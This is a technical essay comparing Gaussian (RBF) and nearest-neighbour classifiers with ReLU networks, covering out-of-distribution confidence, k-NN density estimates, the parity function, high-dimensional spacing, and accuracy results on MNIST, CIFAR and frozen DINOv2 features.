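Another nearest-neighbour score takes account of the classes by dividing the distance to the nearest example by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. This ratio is 0 at x = 1, 0.5 at x = 3 and 0.98 at x = 100. Far from the data, the two distances become nearly equal in relative terms, so the ratio tends to 1, which is also its value on the boundary between two classes. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, report from their earlier work that a threshold on a ratio of distances recognised unknown classes better than a threshold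 on the distance itself. A rule that rejects inputs with a ratio near 1 rejects both distant and ambiguous inputs, without distinguishing between them.

### The k-NN distance as a measure of density

The difference between vote and distance has a neat explanation in terms of probability density, which Bishop sets out in *Nonparametric Methods*. Draw a sphere around x that is just large enough to contain k of the N training inputs, and let V be its volume. If the density p is roughly constant inside the sphere, the share of training inputs that fall there should be about p(x)V. This gives the estimate

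p(x) ≈ k / (N V)

The radius of the sphere is the k-NN distance. In D dimensions, its volume V is proportional to the radius to the power D, so a larger k-NN distance always means a lower estimated density. Sorting inputs by increasing k-NN distance gives the same order as sorting them by decreasing estimated density, so both scores have the same AUROC.

The same sphere gives a density estimate for each class. If k_c of the k neighbours belong to class c, which has N_c training inputs, the estimate is k_c / (N_c V). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the class frequency N_c / N and divides by the overall density k / (N V). N_c, N and V cancel, leaving k_c / k, which is the k-NN vote. Only V depends on how far away the neighbours are, so the vote does not reflect that distance.

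Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs in a plane, and seven of the ten nearest to x belong to class A. If all ten lie within a circle of radius 0.1 around x, the circle's area is about 0.031 and the estimated density is 0.32. If the radius is 10, the area is about 314 and the estimated density falls to 0.00003, but the vote for class A is 0.7 in both cases.

Bishop points out that the density estimate depends on two contradictory assumptions, that the sphere is small enough for the density to be nearly constant inside it and that it is large enough to contain a good number of points. Far from the data, the sphere must reach all the way back to the training inputs and is mostly empty, so the first assumption fails badly. The estimate is also not a true density. At large distances it falls only as the distance to the power −D, which is too slow to offset the growing volume, so its integral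 over the whole space is infinite. We can therefore use it to rank inputs by how unusual they are, but not to calculate the probability of an input beyond a given distance.

k-NN density estimates also span an unwieldy range in high dimensions. For 784 pixel values, doubling the k-NN distance divides the estimated density by 2^784, or about 10^236. Using the distance itself as the score avoids this problem and ranks the inputs in the same order.

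### Gaussian sums with an offset or a very wide unit

Two common features of real networks can undo the guarantee for Gaussian sums or make it useless. One is an output bias, a constant b_c added to the score of each class c. Far from every centre the Gaussian terms vanish, so the class probabilities tend to the softmax of the biases. If we add 3 to the score of class B in the two-point example, the classifier becomes 95% confident in B far from the data on either side. Equal biases do no harm, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

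Unequal biases can make sense when some classes are more common than others. If 90% of the training photographs show cats and 10% show dogs, a bias of log 9 ≈ 2.2 in favour of cats makes the network predict those frequencies when the Gaussian units provide no evidence. That may be a sensible guess for an unclear photograph of a pet, but it is a problem for OOD detection because the network will be 90% confident that any sufficiently distant input is a cat.

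Mendes Júnior and colleagues proved a version of this for support vector machines (SVMs) with Gaussian kernels. Each of these two-class classifiers adds a bias b to a weighted sum of Gaussians centred on some of the training examples, called support vectors, and accepts an input if the total is positive. If b is negative, the SVM accepts inputs only within a bounded region, but if b is positive, it accepts every input far enough from the support vectors. With several classes, each has its own SVM, and an input counts as unknown if all of them reject it, so a single SVM with a positive bias is enough to give every distant input a label. The training data normally determine b, and both signs occur.

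With b = 0, the outcome depends on the training examples. In the two-point example, the Gaussian of class B is larger than that of class A at every positive x, however small both become. An SVM with these two Gaussians would therefore answer "B" at every positive x. The softmax version would also choose B, but with a confidence close to 50% far from the data, so the guarantee is useful only if a program checks the confidence as well as the label. To obtain rejections directly, Mendes Júnior and colleagues propose a modified training method that makes b negative if a regularisation parameter is high enough.

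Networks that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class face a similar problem. They often use the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−s), to turn a score s into a probability. If s is a sum of Gaussians without a bias, it tends to zero far from the data, and every class gets a probability of 50%. A negative bias would lower that probability. Khanna and colleagues avoid the problem by using a Gaussian unit's output directly as each class's probability, so the probability falls to zero far from the data.

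Mendes Júnior and colleagues' proof requires only that each unit's response tend to zero with distance, so it also covers functions that decay more slowly than the Gaussian, such as the inverse multiquadric 1/√(1 + r²). Replacing the Gaussians with this function in the two-point example gives a confidence of 69% at x = 3 and 50.02% at x = 100. Confidence approaches the same limit as with the Gaussians, but much more slowly as distance increases.

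A very wide Gaussian unit has a similar effect. In the two-point example, lowering γ from 1 to 0.0001 for class B's unit and raising the weight of class A's unit from 4 to 8 still leaves the classifier about 98% confident in the right class at both training points. Its confidence is also 98% at x = 3 and 82% at x = 100, and it drops to 51% only about 215 units from the nearest training point. The theorem still holds if γ is the smallest γ of any unit, but the distance it requires rises to 253. Over any realistic range of inputs, the wide unit acts as an output bias, so a network without an explicit bias can still have an implicit one.

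Khanna and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained networks with several layers of Gaussian units. They had added a mechanism to suppress the output whenever an input was far from all the centres in a layer. But training produced at least one extremely wide unit in each layer, whose output stayed close to 1 even at large distances, so the mechanism rarely took effect. They then multiplied each unit's output by the ratio of its current γ to its initial γ, which weakens a unit as it widens. Their experience suggests that ordinary training won't necessarily keep the units narrow, even in a network designed to detect distant inputs.

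### Tests with noise and altered digits

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared Gaussian and linear units on MNIST. They generated 10,000 noise inputs by drawing each of the 784 pixel values from a standard normal distribution. Since none of these inputs shows a digit, they counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error. They also tested the classifiers on test images altered by shifting every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction increased the classifier's loss. People can still read these altered digits easily.

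The classifiers included softmax regression, which is linear, and a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Like a ReLU network, a maxout network is piecewise linear. The RBF network had no hidden layers and a separate Gaussian output for each class.

| Classifier | Errors on noise | Mean confidence in those errors | Errors on altered digits | Mean confidence in those errors |
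|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | 98.35% | 92.8% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| RBF network | 0% | none made | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The output design explains part of the difference on noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the maxout network a separate sigmoid output for each class, its error rate fell from 98.35% to 68%. That is still high, so the unbounded growth of the scores probably matters too. The errors were also spread very unevenly across classes. The original maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as the digit 5 and none as 8. A convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 93.4% on 1,000 noise inputs and classified about half of its false positives as frogs.

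The RBF network's perfect score adds little to the theory, because this kind of noise is extremely far from any digit. About two-thirds of the pixel values fall outside the valid range of 0 to 1. A typical noise input is more than 28 from every MNIST image, while two valid images can be at most 28 apart. At a distance of 28, a Gaussian output with a single width is below 0.5 as long as γ exceeds about 0.0009, so even a very wide unit gives this noise a low output.

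A perfect score on noise also does not imply low confidence far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on the same kind of noise, without reducing its accuracy on clean digits. The network is piecewise linear, so it should still become confident farther out. A single step in the direction that raised a class probability was enough to make it produce errors again.

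The altered digits are a harder test because they lie much closer to the data. Shifting each of 784 pixels by 0.25 moves an image a distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7. The RBF network misclassified more than half of the altered digits. However, its mean confidence was only 1.2% on these mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits, so rejecting low-confidence answers could have caught most of the mistakes. Confidence can fall this low only because the ten outputs are separate rather than combined by softmax.

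The attack took only one step, so the result does not rule out confident mistakes after a longer search. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested several classifiers on digits altered to fool the maxout network. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 54.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for softmax regression and the maxout network. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. Near the data, the RBF network therefore shares some of the linear models' mistakes, and its main advantage is that it makes them with low confidence.

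## Why classifiers that respond only near training points need more examples

A Gaussian unit responds only near its centre, so its confidence falls far from the data. This property is also the usual explanation for the lower accuracy of Gaussian networks. Each training example affects a local classifier's predictions only for nearby inputs, and when each input consists of many values, most new inputs are not close to any example. A ReLU network can apply what it has learned over longer distances, so it should need fewer examples. Each step of this argument depends on conditions that sometimes fail.

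### Precision and recall of a single unit

Goodfellow and colleagues describe the difference between linear and Gaussian units as a trade-off between precision and recall. For a unit that detects cats, precision is the share of the inputs activating it that show cats, and recall is the share of cat pictures that activate it. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, so it has high recall but also responds strongly to unfamiliar inputs. A Gaussian unit responds only near one point, so it rarely responds to the wrong thing but misses most cats. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that Gaussian units cannot generalise very well, because any significant transformation of the input changes their output.

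If we add a vector v to an input, the weighted sum of a linear unit changes by w·v, which is zero whenever v is at right angles to the weight vector w. With d input values, the sum therefore stays the same along d − 1 independent directions. The output of a Gaussian unit falls from 1 at its centre to exp(−γ‖v‖²), whatever the direction of v. If we start at the centre and brighten all 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image by 0.1, ‖v‖² is 7.84, and with γ = 1 the output drops from 1 to 0.0004. The same brightening doesn't change the output of a linear unit whose weights add up to zero.

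Ignoring most directions helps a unit when they are irrelevant to the class, as overall brightness usually is, but it also lets an input move any distance in those directions without weakening the response. Gaussian units have low recall, which a network can make up for by having more of them.

### How far away the nearest example is

If n training inputs are scattered evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube with sides of length s contains n s^d of them on average. This equals 1 when s = n^(−1/d), which is a common estimate of the spacing between neighbours. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) use the same reasoning in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* to show that, in high dimensions, a local average has to cover almost the whole range of the data.

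| Dimensions | Spacing with 50,000 examples | Examples needed for a spacing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10^100 |

These spacings are sides of cubes, and straight-line distances are longer in high dimensions. With 100 dimensions and 50,000 examples, the nearest example is roughly 3 away from a random new input, while an average example is about 4.1 away. A Gaussian unit with γ = 1 outputs only 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Lowering γ to 0.077 raises the nearest unit's output to 0.5, but it also raises the average unit's output to 0.28, and the network has 50,000 units. No value of γ makes a unit respond strongly to nearby inputs and weakly to all others.

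Ordinary test inputs can therefore be far from a Gaussian network's training data relative to the width of its Gaussians. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is not rare in high dimensions when the width is smaller than the scale of the data. Without an output bias, a Gaussian classifier usually gives such an input the label of the nearest training example. That example is hardly closer than the others, so its label is weak evidence of the input's class.

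For many methods that predict with local averages, the expected error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. If 100 examples are enough for a given accuracy in one dimension, the same accuracy takes about 10,000 in six dimensions and 100 million in sixteen.

This does not yet show that ReLU networks need fewer examples. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) proves that no regression method can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than n^(−2/(2+d)) if we assume only that the target function has a limited slope. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (Banerjee and Sarkar, 2026) notes that ReLU networks face the same difficulty unless the target has additional structure, such as being built from functions of a few variables each. The argument against local classifiers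 therefore holds only if real tasks have structure that extends over long distances and training a ReLU network finds it.

### Parity: half a million Gaussians or twenty ReLUs

The parity function is a standard example of such structure. It returns +1 if a string of d bits contains an even number of ones and −1 if the number is odd. Flipping any single bit changes the output, so a string's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label.

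Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, considered classifiers that add up Gaussians of equal width, each centred on one of the 2^d possible strings, plus an output bias. They proved that such a classifier needs at least 2^(d−1) non-zero weights to classify every string correctly. That is 512 Gaussians for d = 10 and 524,288 for d = 20. If the centres are training inputs, the classifier needs at least as many distinct training examples.

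The proof starts with one bit and no bias term. The Gaussians centred on inputs 0 and 1 have weights a_0 and a_1, and each outputs g < 1 at the other input. To get both signs right, we need a_0 + g a_1 > 0 and a_1 + g a_0 < 0, which is possible only if a_0 is positive and a_1 is negative. By adding one bit at a time, Bengio and colleagues show that every string needs a non-zero weight with the same sign as its parity.

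A bias has the same effect on every string as adding one constant to all 2^d weights. If two strings of opposite parity both had zero weight, replacing the bias with this constant would give them equal weights, but their weights must have opposite signs. All the strings with zero weight must therefore have the same parity, so at most 2^(d−1) strings can have zero weight. The bound can't be improved, because a negative bias and equal positive weights on all the even strings solve the problem.

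A ReLU network can use the fact that parity depends only on the number of ones, s. It needs d units, each of which adds up all the bits:

f = 1 − 2 max(0, s) + 4 max(0, s − 1) − 4 max(0, s − 2) + … ± 4 max(0, s − d + 1)

This function zigzags between 1 at even values of s and −1 at odd ones. It takes 10 units for d = 10 and 20 units for d = 20. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a similar network with d + 1 units and no constant in the output. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) uses three ReLU units to make a bump at each even value of s. Each bump is local in s but extends without limit in all other directions. With ten bits, one bump covers all 210 strings that contain exactly four ones.

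The zigzag network also shows the drawback of extending a pattern so far. With d = 10, its last segment keeps rising by 2 for every unit of s. An input whose ten values add up to 100 isn't a bit string, but the network gives it a score of 181, which corresponds to near-certainty that its parity is even.

The theorem depends heavily on where the centres are. Bengio and colleagues show that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if the centres don't have to be possible inputs. They place the centres along the cube's diagonal, from the all-zeros string to the all-ones string, with weights of alternating sign. For d = 20, neighbouring centres are 0.22 apart, while a string with ten ones is 2.2 from the nearest centre. With γ = 28 to keep the units distinct, that string's score is about 10^−61. Its sign is correct, but the confidence is practically 50% unless the output weights are enormous.

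Another of their results, which holds wherever the centres are, is that the score from k Gaussians of equal width plus a bias can cross zero at most 2k times along any straight line. A wavy boundary that a line crosses 19 times therefore needs at least 10 Gaussians. A single layer of ReLU units has no advantage here, because with n units the score has at most n bends along a line and crosses zero at most n + 1 times, so 19 crossings need at least 18 units.

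Depth lets a ReLU network compute a function that rises and falls many times using few units. Two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output into another such pair doubles the number of rises and falls. Ten layers of two units, or 20 units in total, produce a function that crosses the halfway level 1,024 times. A sum of Gaussians needs at least 512 units to cross it that often.

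### Whether training finds the compact solution

Training may not find a small ReLU network that represents parity, even though one exists. Shoshani and Shamir analysed networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise from Gaussian random starting weights. They proved that the number of steps needed to learn any fixed parity over many bits, including the parity of all d bits, grows exponentially with the number of bits involved. The gradient is exponentially small for almost all weights, so the weights move almost at random. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can recover which bits matter from a number of examples proportional to d, so the data contain enough information.

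The outcome also depends on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proved that gradient descent learns the parity of all d bits efficiently if each hidden weight starts at exactly +1 or −1, but not if the weights start from a Gaussian distribution. If the bits are written as ±1, a weighted sum with weights of ±1 already determines the parity, and training only has to find suitable output weights. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a special case. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) finds that parity can remain difficult to learn even for models whose training has no spurious local minima (poor solutions that no small change improves).

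Local classifiers can do far worse than guessing at parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. Bengio and colleagues trained an SVM with Gaussian units on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits, and it got 90% of 20,000 new strings wrong. Most of the new strings differed from some training string in one bit. The SVM gave them that string's label, which is always wrong because changing one bit changes the parity.

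Parity is thus good evidence that local classifiers cannot learn some simple rules from few examples, but it gives little reason to think that ReLU networks learn them in practice. It is also an extreme case. Changing one pixel in a photograph almost never changes the correct label from cat to dog, so near neighbours are much more informative for photographs than for parity.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

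The cube calculation assumes that the data fill all the dimensions. Photographs of one object from different angles and in different light have thousands of pixel values, but perhaps only a few things vary between them. The photographs then lie near a low-dimensional surface, whose number of dimensions is called their intrinsic dimension. If the intrinsic dimension is 10, the spacing between 50,000 examples is about 0.34 times the size of the surface, even if each image has 3,072 pixel values.

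Kpotufe proved that k-NN regression, which averages the values of the k nearest examples, benefits from this automatically. For suitable k, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where d is now the intrinsic dimension near the input. The proof balances two sources of error:

- averaging over k examples leaves random noise in proportion to 1/k
- the neighbours differ from the input by an amount that grows with the squared k-NN distance, which is proportional to (k/n)^(2/d)

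Kpotufe's rule for choosing k increases it until these two quantities are about equal, so the user doesn't have to know or estimate d. The dimension can also vary from place to place, as in a dataset that combines curves and sheets.

The number of examples needed still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension d. If we ignore constants, reducing the squared error to 0.01 takes 10^(d+2) examples, or 10,000 for d = 2 and a trillion for d = 10. Low intrinsic dimension also helps ReLU networks. Banerjee and Sarkar cite several proofs of this, which assume a network chosen with the dimension in mind. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes the task easier for both local and non-local methods, but does not necessarily close the gap between them.

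The rest of the gap depends on how often the label changes along the surface. If the labels alternate in a regular pattern with three bands in each of ten directions, there are 3^10 = 59,049 separate blocks. A 1-NN classifier with 50,000 examples will have no example in some of those blocks, even though the pattern can be described in one sentence. If each class instead covers one large, smooth patch, a local classifier is at little disadvantage.

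Locality can even be an advantage when a function varies much faster in some places than in others. Banerjee and Sarkar fitted ReLU networks to 1,000 noisy points from a curve that oscillates rapidly near zero and slowly elsewhere. One small network trained on all the points smoothed the oscillations away, with a median squared error of 0.023. Training a separate network for each query on its five nearest neighbours reduced the error to 0.003. But this problem had only one input variable, so neighbours were always close.

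Adapting to a surface has no obvious drawback for OOD detection. An input far off the surface is still far from every training example, so the k-NN distance flags it.

### How the width sets both accuracy and loss of confidence

Gaussian networks don't have to use narrow units, and very wide ones behave almost like linear units. Keerthi and Lin (2003), in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, analysed what happens to a Gaussian SVM at extreme widths. When γ is small, a unit centred on training input x_i is approximately

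exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) ≈ 1 − γ‖x‖² − γ‖x_i‖² + 2γ x·x_i

SVM training makes the weights sum to zero, which removes the terms 1 and γ‖x‖². The remaining terms are constant or linear in x. The linear part shrinks with γ, so the weights must grow in proportion to 1/γ to compensate. Keerthi and Lin proved that if the penalty for training errors also grows in this proportion, the Gaussian SVM converges to an ordinary linear SVM at every fixed input. If the penalty stays fixed as γ shrinks, the SVM eventually assigns every point to the larger class. With very narrow units and a large enough penalty, it assigns points to the smaller class only in tiny regions around that class's training examples.

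At any fixed width, the units' outputs vanish far enough from the data. With wide units, the classifier is nearly linear around the data and loses confidence only much farther out. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if the width σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²), is four times the diameter of the data, every unit's output stays between 0.969 and 1 throughout the data.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose each input has one value that is −1 for class A and 1 for class B. It also has 100 values between 0 and 1 that are irrelevant to the class. Each class has one training example, and both examples have the same irrelevant values. We set the output weights so that the correct class leads by 4 at both examples, which gives a confidence of 98.2%. If a new input's irrelevant values are a distance ρ from those of the training examples, the lead is 4 exp(−γρ²). For a typical new input, ρ is about 4.1.

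| γ | Output weight | Confidence on a typical new input | ρ at which confidence falls to 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 50% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 68% | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 97% | 21 |
| 0.0001 | 10,002 | 98% | 215 |
| Linear classifier | – | 98% | never |

Since the irrelevant values lie between 0 and 1, ρ cannot exceed 10. With γ = 0.01 the classifier is about as confident on new inputs as the linear one, but its confidence stays above 80% for every permitted setting of the irrelevant values. With γ = 1 its confidence falls early enough to reject strange inputs, but it also rejects nearly all ordinary ones. Keerthi and Lin conclude that a full search over widths makes it unnecessary to try a linear SVM separately. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tunes the width for accuracy alone may get a nearly linear classifier that is overconfident over the whole realistic range.

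Larger output weights reduce the conflict. If the lead at the training examples is 40 instead of 4, γ = 0.156 gives 95% confidence on a typical new input and 51% at ρ = 6.7, well within the permitted range. But no weights or width let the classifier separate a typical new input from an OOD input that has the same value of 1 and is equally far from the training examples, because it responds identically to both. More training examples would bring ordinary inputs closer to a centre and allow narrower units. In 100 dimensions the gain is small, since 50,000 examples only reduce the distance from about 4.1 to about 3.

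## How much accuracy Gaussian and nearest-neighbour classifiers lose

Distance-based classifiers have lost as little as 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits and as much as 24 points on small photographs. Most of the comparisons change more than the type of unit, so those other changes may explain part of the loss.

### Handwritten digits

Early tests found almost no loss of accuracy. *Handwritten Digit Recognition Using K Nearest-Neighbor, Radial-Basis Function, and Backpropagation Neural Networks* (Lee, 1991) compared an RBF network, k-NN and an early convolutional network on a large database of digits, and all three had similarly low error rates. The convolutional network took the longest to train but needed the least memory and classified fastest, while k-NN needed a prohibitive amount of memory. The convolutional network could mistake inputs that were not digits for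 digits, and the RBF network's confidence was more useful for rejecting ambiguous inputs.

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists the results of many methods on MNIST. All the methods in the table below learned from the same 60,000 digits, without straightened or artificially distorted copies. Most of the figures come from a 1998 comparison by LeCun and other colleagues. The list gives no reference for the Gaussian SVM.

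| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| k-NN on pixels | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network, 1,000 hidden units | 4.5% |
| RBF network, 1,000 Gaussian units | 3.6% |
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers (500 and 150 units) | 2.95% |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 0.95% |

LeNet-5 made about a quarter as many errors as the RBF network, but the type of unit is not the only difference between them. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. Distances between images do not depend on the layout of the pixels, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the errors of k-NN, the RBF network or the SVM.

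Fully connected networks are a fairer comparison, because they also have no built-in knowledge of the pixel layout. The RBF network made fewer errors than the fully connected network with the same number of hidden units, and the SVM made fewer than either fully connected network in the table. However, those fully connected networks had sigmoid-shaped units rather than ReLUs, and training methods have improved since. Goodfellow and colleagues report an error of 0.94% for a maxout network, which is piecewise linear, and 0.78% for a larger one also trained on adversarially altered digits. Neither network used the pixel layout, and both were about half a percentage point more accurate than the Gaussian SVM.

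The difference between the SVM and the RBF network is larger than that, although both add up Gaussians of pixel distances. The RBF network's centres came from clustering the images of each digit separately, ignoring which images are easily confused with other digits. An SVM chooses its centres and weights together to separate the classes, and its training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. The SVM may also have had more units, so better training may not explain the whole improvement.

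The error of k-NN depends heavily on preprocessing and on how it measures distance. Straightening slanted digits first reduces the error from 5.0% to 2.4%. A distance that disregards small shifts, rotations and changes of stroke thickness reduces it to 1.1%, and one that lets a digit deform to match another reaches 0.52%, which is better than LeNet-5. Even for Euclidean distance without preprocessing, the list has two k-NN entries, with errors of 5.0% and 3.09%. LeCun and colleagues note that centring the digits by their outer edges instead of their centre of mass can improve k-NN and SVMs.

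### The same backbone with a Gaussian hidden layer

For a closer comparison, Barbu and Mou trained standard convolutional networks and networks whose last hidden layer consisted of Gaussian units. Both types used the same kind of backbone to turn pixels into features, a small LeNet for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Gaussian networks learned the width of each unit during training. Their output layer had no bias, so features far from every Gaussian centre produced scores close to zero.

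The table shows averages over ten training runs. Each AUROC is also an average over three OOD test sets.

| Training set | Test error, standard network | Test error, RBF network | AUROC, standard network | AUROC, RBF network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53% | 0.65% | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.99% | 18.40% | 0.865 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.18% | 50.23% | 0.766 | 0.671 |

The Gaussian layer adds 12 errors per 10,000 digits on MNIST. It triples the number of errors on CIFAR-10 and nearly doubles the number on CIFAR-100.

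Barbu and Mou tuned both types of network for the lowest average test error, so the tuning did not obviously favour either, but other conditions may have differed. The standard networks' results came from code written for DUQ, another OOD detection method. Barbu and Mou also describe training the backbones on randomly cropped images, which usually reduces test error, but do not say whether the RBF networks were trained this way too. Such differences may explain some of a 12-point or 24-point gap, but probably not most of it.

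### Why the Gaussian layer detected OOD images less well

On both CIFAR datasets, the RBF network was worse at detecting all three OOD test sets, by 0.08 to 0.10 in AUROC, even though a Gaussian layer's output is sure to approach zero far from its centres. Barbu and Mou used each image's largest class score to detect OOD inputs, treating low scores as a sign of OOD. This works only if ordinary test images get high scores. An RBF network that has learned its task badly gives many of them low scores too, because their features are not close to any suitable centre.

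Suppose that a network correctly gives every OOD image a low confidence score, between 0 and 0.2. If 60% of the ordinary images score above 0.2 and the scores of the other 40% have the same distribution as those of the OOD images, the AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It is below 1 because a detector can't use the scores to separate OOD images from the ordinary images that the network fails to recognise.

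Feature collapse may also contribute, since the features come from an ordinary convolutional backbone. Barbu and Mou acknowledge the same weakness in their bounded units, which also follow a standard backbone. Learned widths could make the problem worse, because ordinary training does not necessarily keep the units narrow.

The MNIST results suggest that poor fitting is not the only cause of poor detection. The RBF network recognised digits well, and it detected handwritten letters (AUROC 0.986 against 0.983) and Fashion-MNIST clothing (0.998 against 0.989) slightly better than the standard network. But on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs its AUROC was only 0.899, compared with 0.995 for the standard network, and it varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.040). The photographs look far less like digits than the letters do, so how similar images look to a person is a poor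 guide to how close they are in these features. Barbu and Mou do not explain the low average, but feature collapse is a plausible cause.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

A classifier can have a high test error because it fits its training data poorly, or because it fits the training data well but fails to generalise to new examples. We can distinguish these cases by measuring the training error, which is high in the first and low in the second. A 1-NN classifier, for example, has a training error of zero unless identical images have different labels, because each training image is its own nearest neighbour. All its errors on new images are therefore failures to generalise.

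Local classifiers are said to need more examples to generalise, but that is not a reason to expect a Gaussian network to get its own training examples wrong. If the network has a Gaussian unit centred on each distinct training input, and all the units have the same width, some set of output weights will reproduce the training labels exactly. Barbu and Mou also cite a theorem by Park and Sandberg that RBF networks with enough units can approximate a very broad class of functions as closely as we like. A high training error therefore suggests that the network has too few units or that training has failed to find good parameter values.

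Barbu and Mou observed high training errors in their RBF networks, although they give no figures. They think training most probably got stuck in a local optimum. This fits the variation between runs, since different random starts could lead to solutions of very different quality. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the test error was 5 percentage points for the RBF network and 0.09 for the standard network. In the same experiments, Barbu and Mou also gradually reshaped a trained ReLU network into one with bounded units, which had a test error of only 6.18% on CIFAR-10.

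The formula for a Gaussian unit shows why it is hard to train. Gradient descent moves a centre z according to how much the unit's output changes when z moves. At a distance r from the training example x, the size of this gradient is

2γr exp(−γr²)

With γ = 1, the gradient of a Gaussian unit's output with respect to its centre has magnitude 0.74 at a distance of 1, 0.0007 at a distance of 3 and about 10^−10 at a distance of 5. So a unit that starts far from all the training examples hardly moves, and one that starts near a few of them learns almost nothing from the rest. For a ReLU unit that is on, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input x itself, which does not shrink with distance. Barbu and Mou argue that this sensitivity to distant signals helps standard units during training but is a disadvantage afterwards, when the units may respond strongly to inputs far from the data.

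Goodfellow and colleagues also had difficulty training various networks with quadratic units, including RBF networks with several layers. Every network with enough quadratic inhibition to resist adversarial changes had a high training error when they trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. They conclude that models that are easy to optimise are easy to fool, but suggest that better optimisation methods might make it possible to train more resistant ones.

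Their argument that RBF units cannot generalise well is reasonable for a single unit, but their experiments with deep networks do not test it, because a network that cannot fit its training data gives us little information about how well it would generalise if it could.

"Weaker generalisation" therefore describes k-NN on pixels well, since k-NN has no fitting problem and still does much worse than a convolutional network. For deep RBF networks, "harder to train" is better supported, but without the training errors we cannot divide the 18.40% test error on CIFAR-10 between the two causes. If the RBF network got 15% of its training images wrong, for instance, its error would rise by only 3.4 points on new images, compared with 5.99 points for a standard network with no training errors and a test error of 5.99%. The RBF network's poor results on CIFAR could then be entirely a failure to fit.

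### Nearest neighbours on pretrained features

Both problems shrink if another network has already learned good features. k-NN has no weights to fit, so it cannot get stuck in a local optimum. If the features place images of the same kind close together, a new image is also likely to have relevant neighbours, even if their pixels differ greatly. In a small experiment of this kind in the 1998 MNIST comparison, replacing the last layer of LeNet-4, another convolutional network, with k-NN left the test error at 1.1% and made it easier to reject doubtful digits.

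Researchers now routinely do the same with much larger networks. They freeze the network, compute features for a labelled training set, and either store the features for k-NN or train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on features from DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. With the 300-million-parameter version and the full ImageNet training set, k-NN classified 83.5% of the validation images correctly and the linear probe 86.3%. k-NN therefore made about 20% more errors than the linear probe, compared with roughly 200% more for the Gaussian layer on CIFAR-10.

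The voting rule has some effect on accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues got 81.1% from the single nearest image and 83.2% from an equal vote among several neighbours. Equal voting became less accurate as it included neighbours further away, which suggests that it gives distant neighbours too much weight. Giving the i-th neighbour a weight of 1/(2 + i) avoided this decline and raised accuracy to 83.6%.

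Another common rule makes k-NN almost the same as an RBF network. *Growing to See* (2026) and *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) both weight each neighbour by exp(s/0.07), where s is the cosine similarity, or the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. They then divide the weights by their sum. If we scale all vectors to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is d² = 2 − 2s, so

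exp(s/0.07) = constant × exp(−d²/0.14)

Each neighbour's weight is therefore a Gaussian of its distance, with γ ≈ 7.1. Dividing the weights by their sum does not change which class scores highest, so a sum of Gaussians centred on the k nearest training images would give the same labels. Geirhos and colleagues also measured 83.6% accuracy with this type of vote. With good features and no training of its own, a Gaussian classifier can thus come within three points of a linear one on ImageNet.

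The sum of the unnormalised votes would also fall as an input's features moved away from the stored ones, whereas the normalised votes always add up to 1. However, vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, which limits how far the sum can fall.

### Differences between the two tests on frozen features

k-NN and linear probes often get different information, even on the same frozen network. In *Growing to See*, the linear classifier receives a summary vector for the whole image and the average of the vectors for its parts, while k-NN receives only the summary vector. The linear classifier also learns from randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images, whereas k-NN stores one central crop of each. This extra information contributes to the difference in accuracy, so the difference may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using neighbours.

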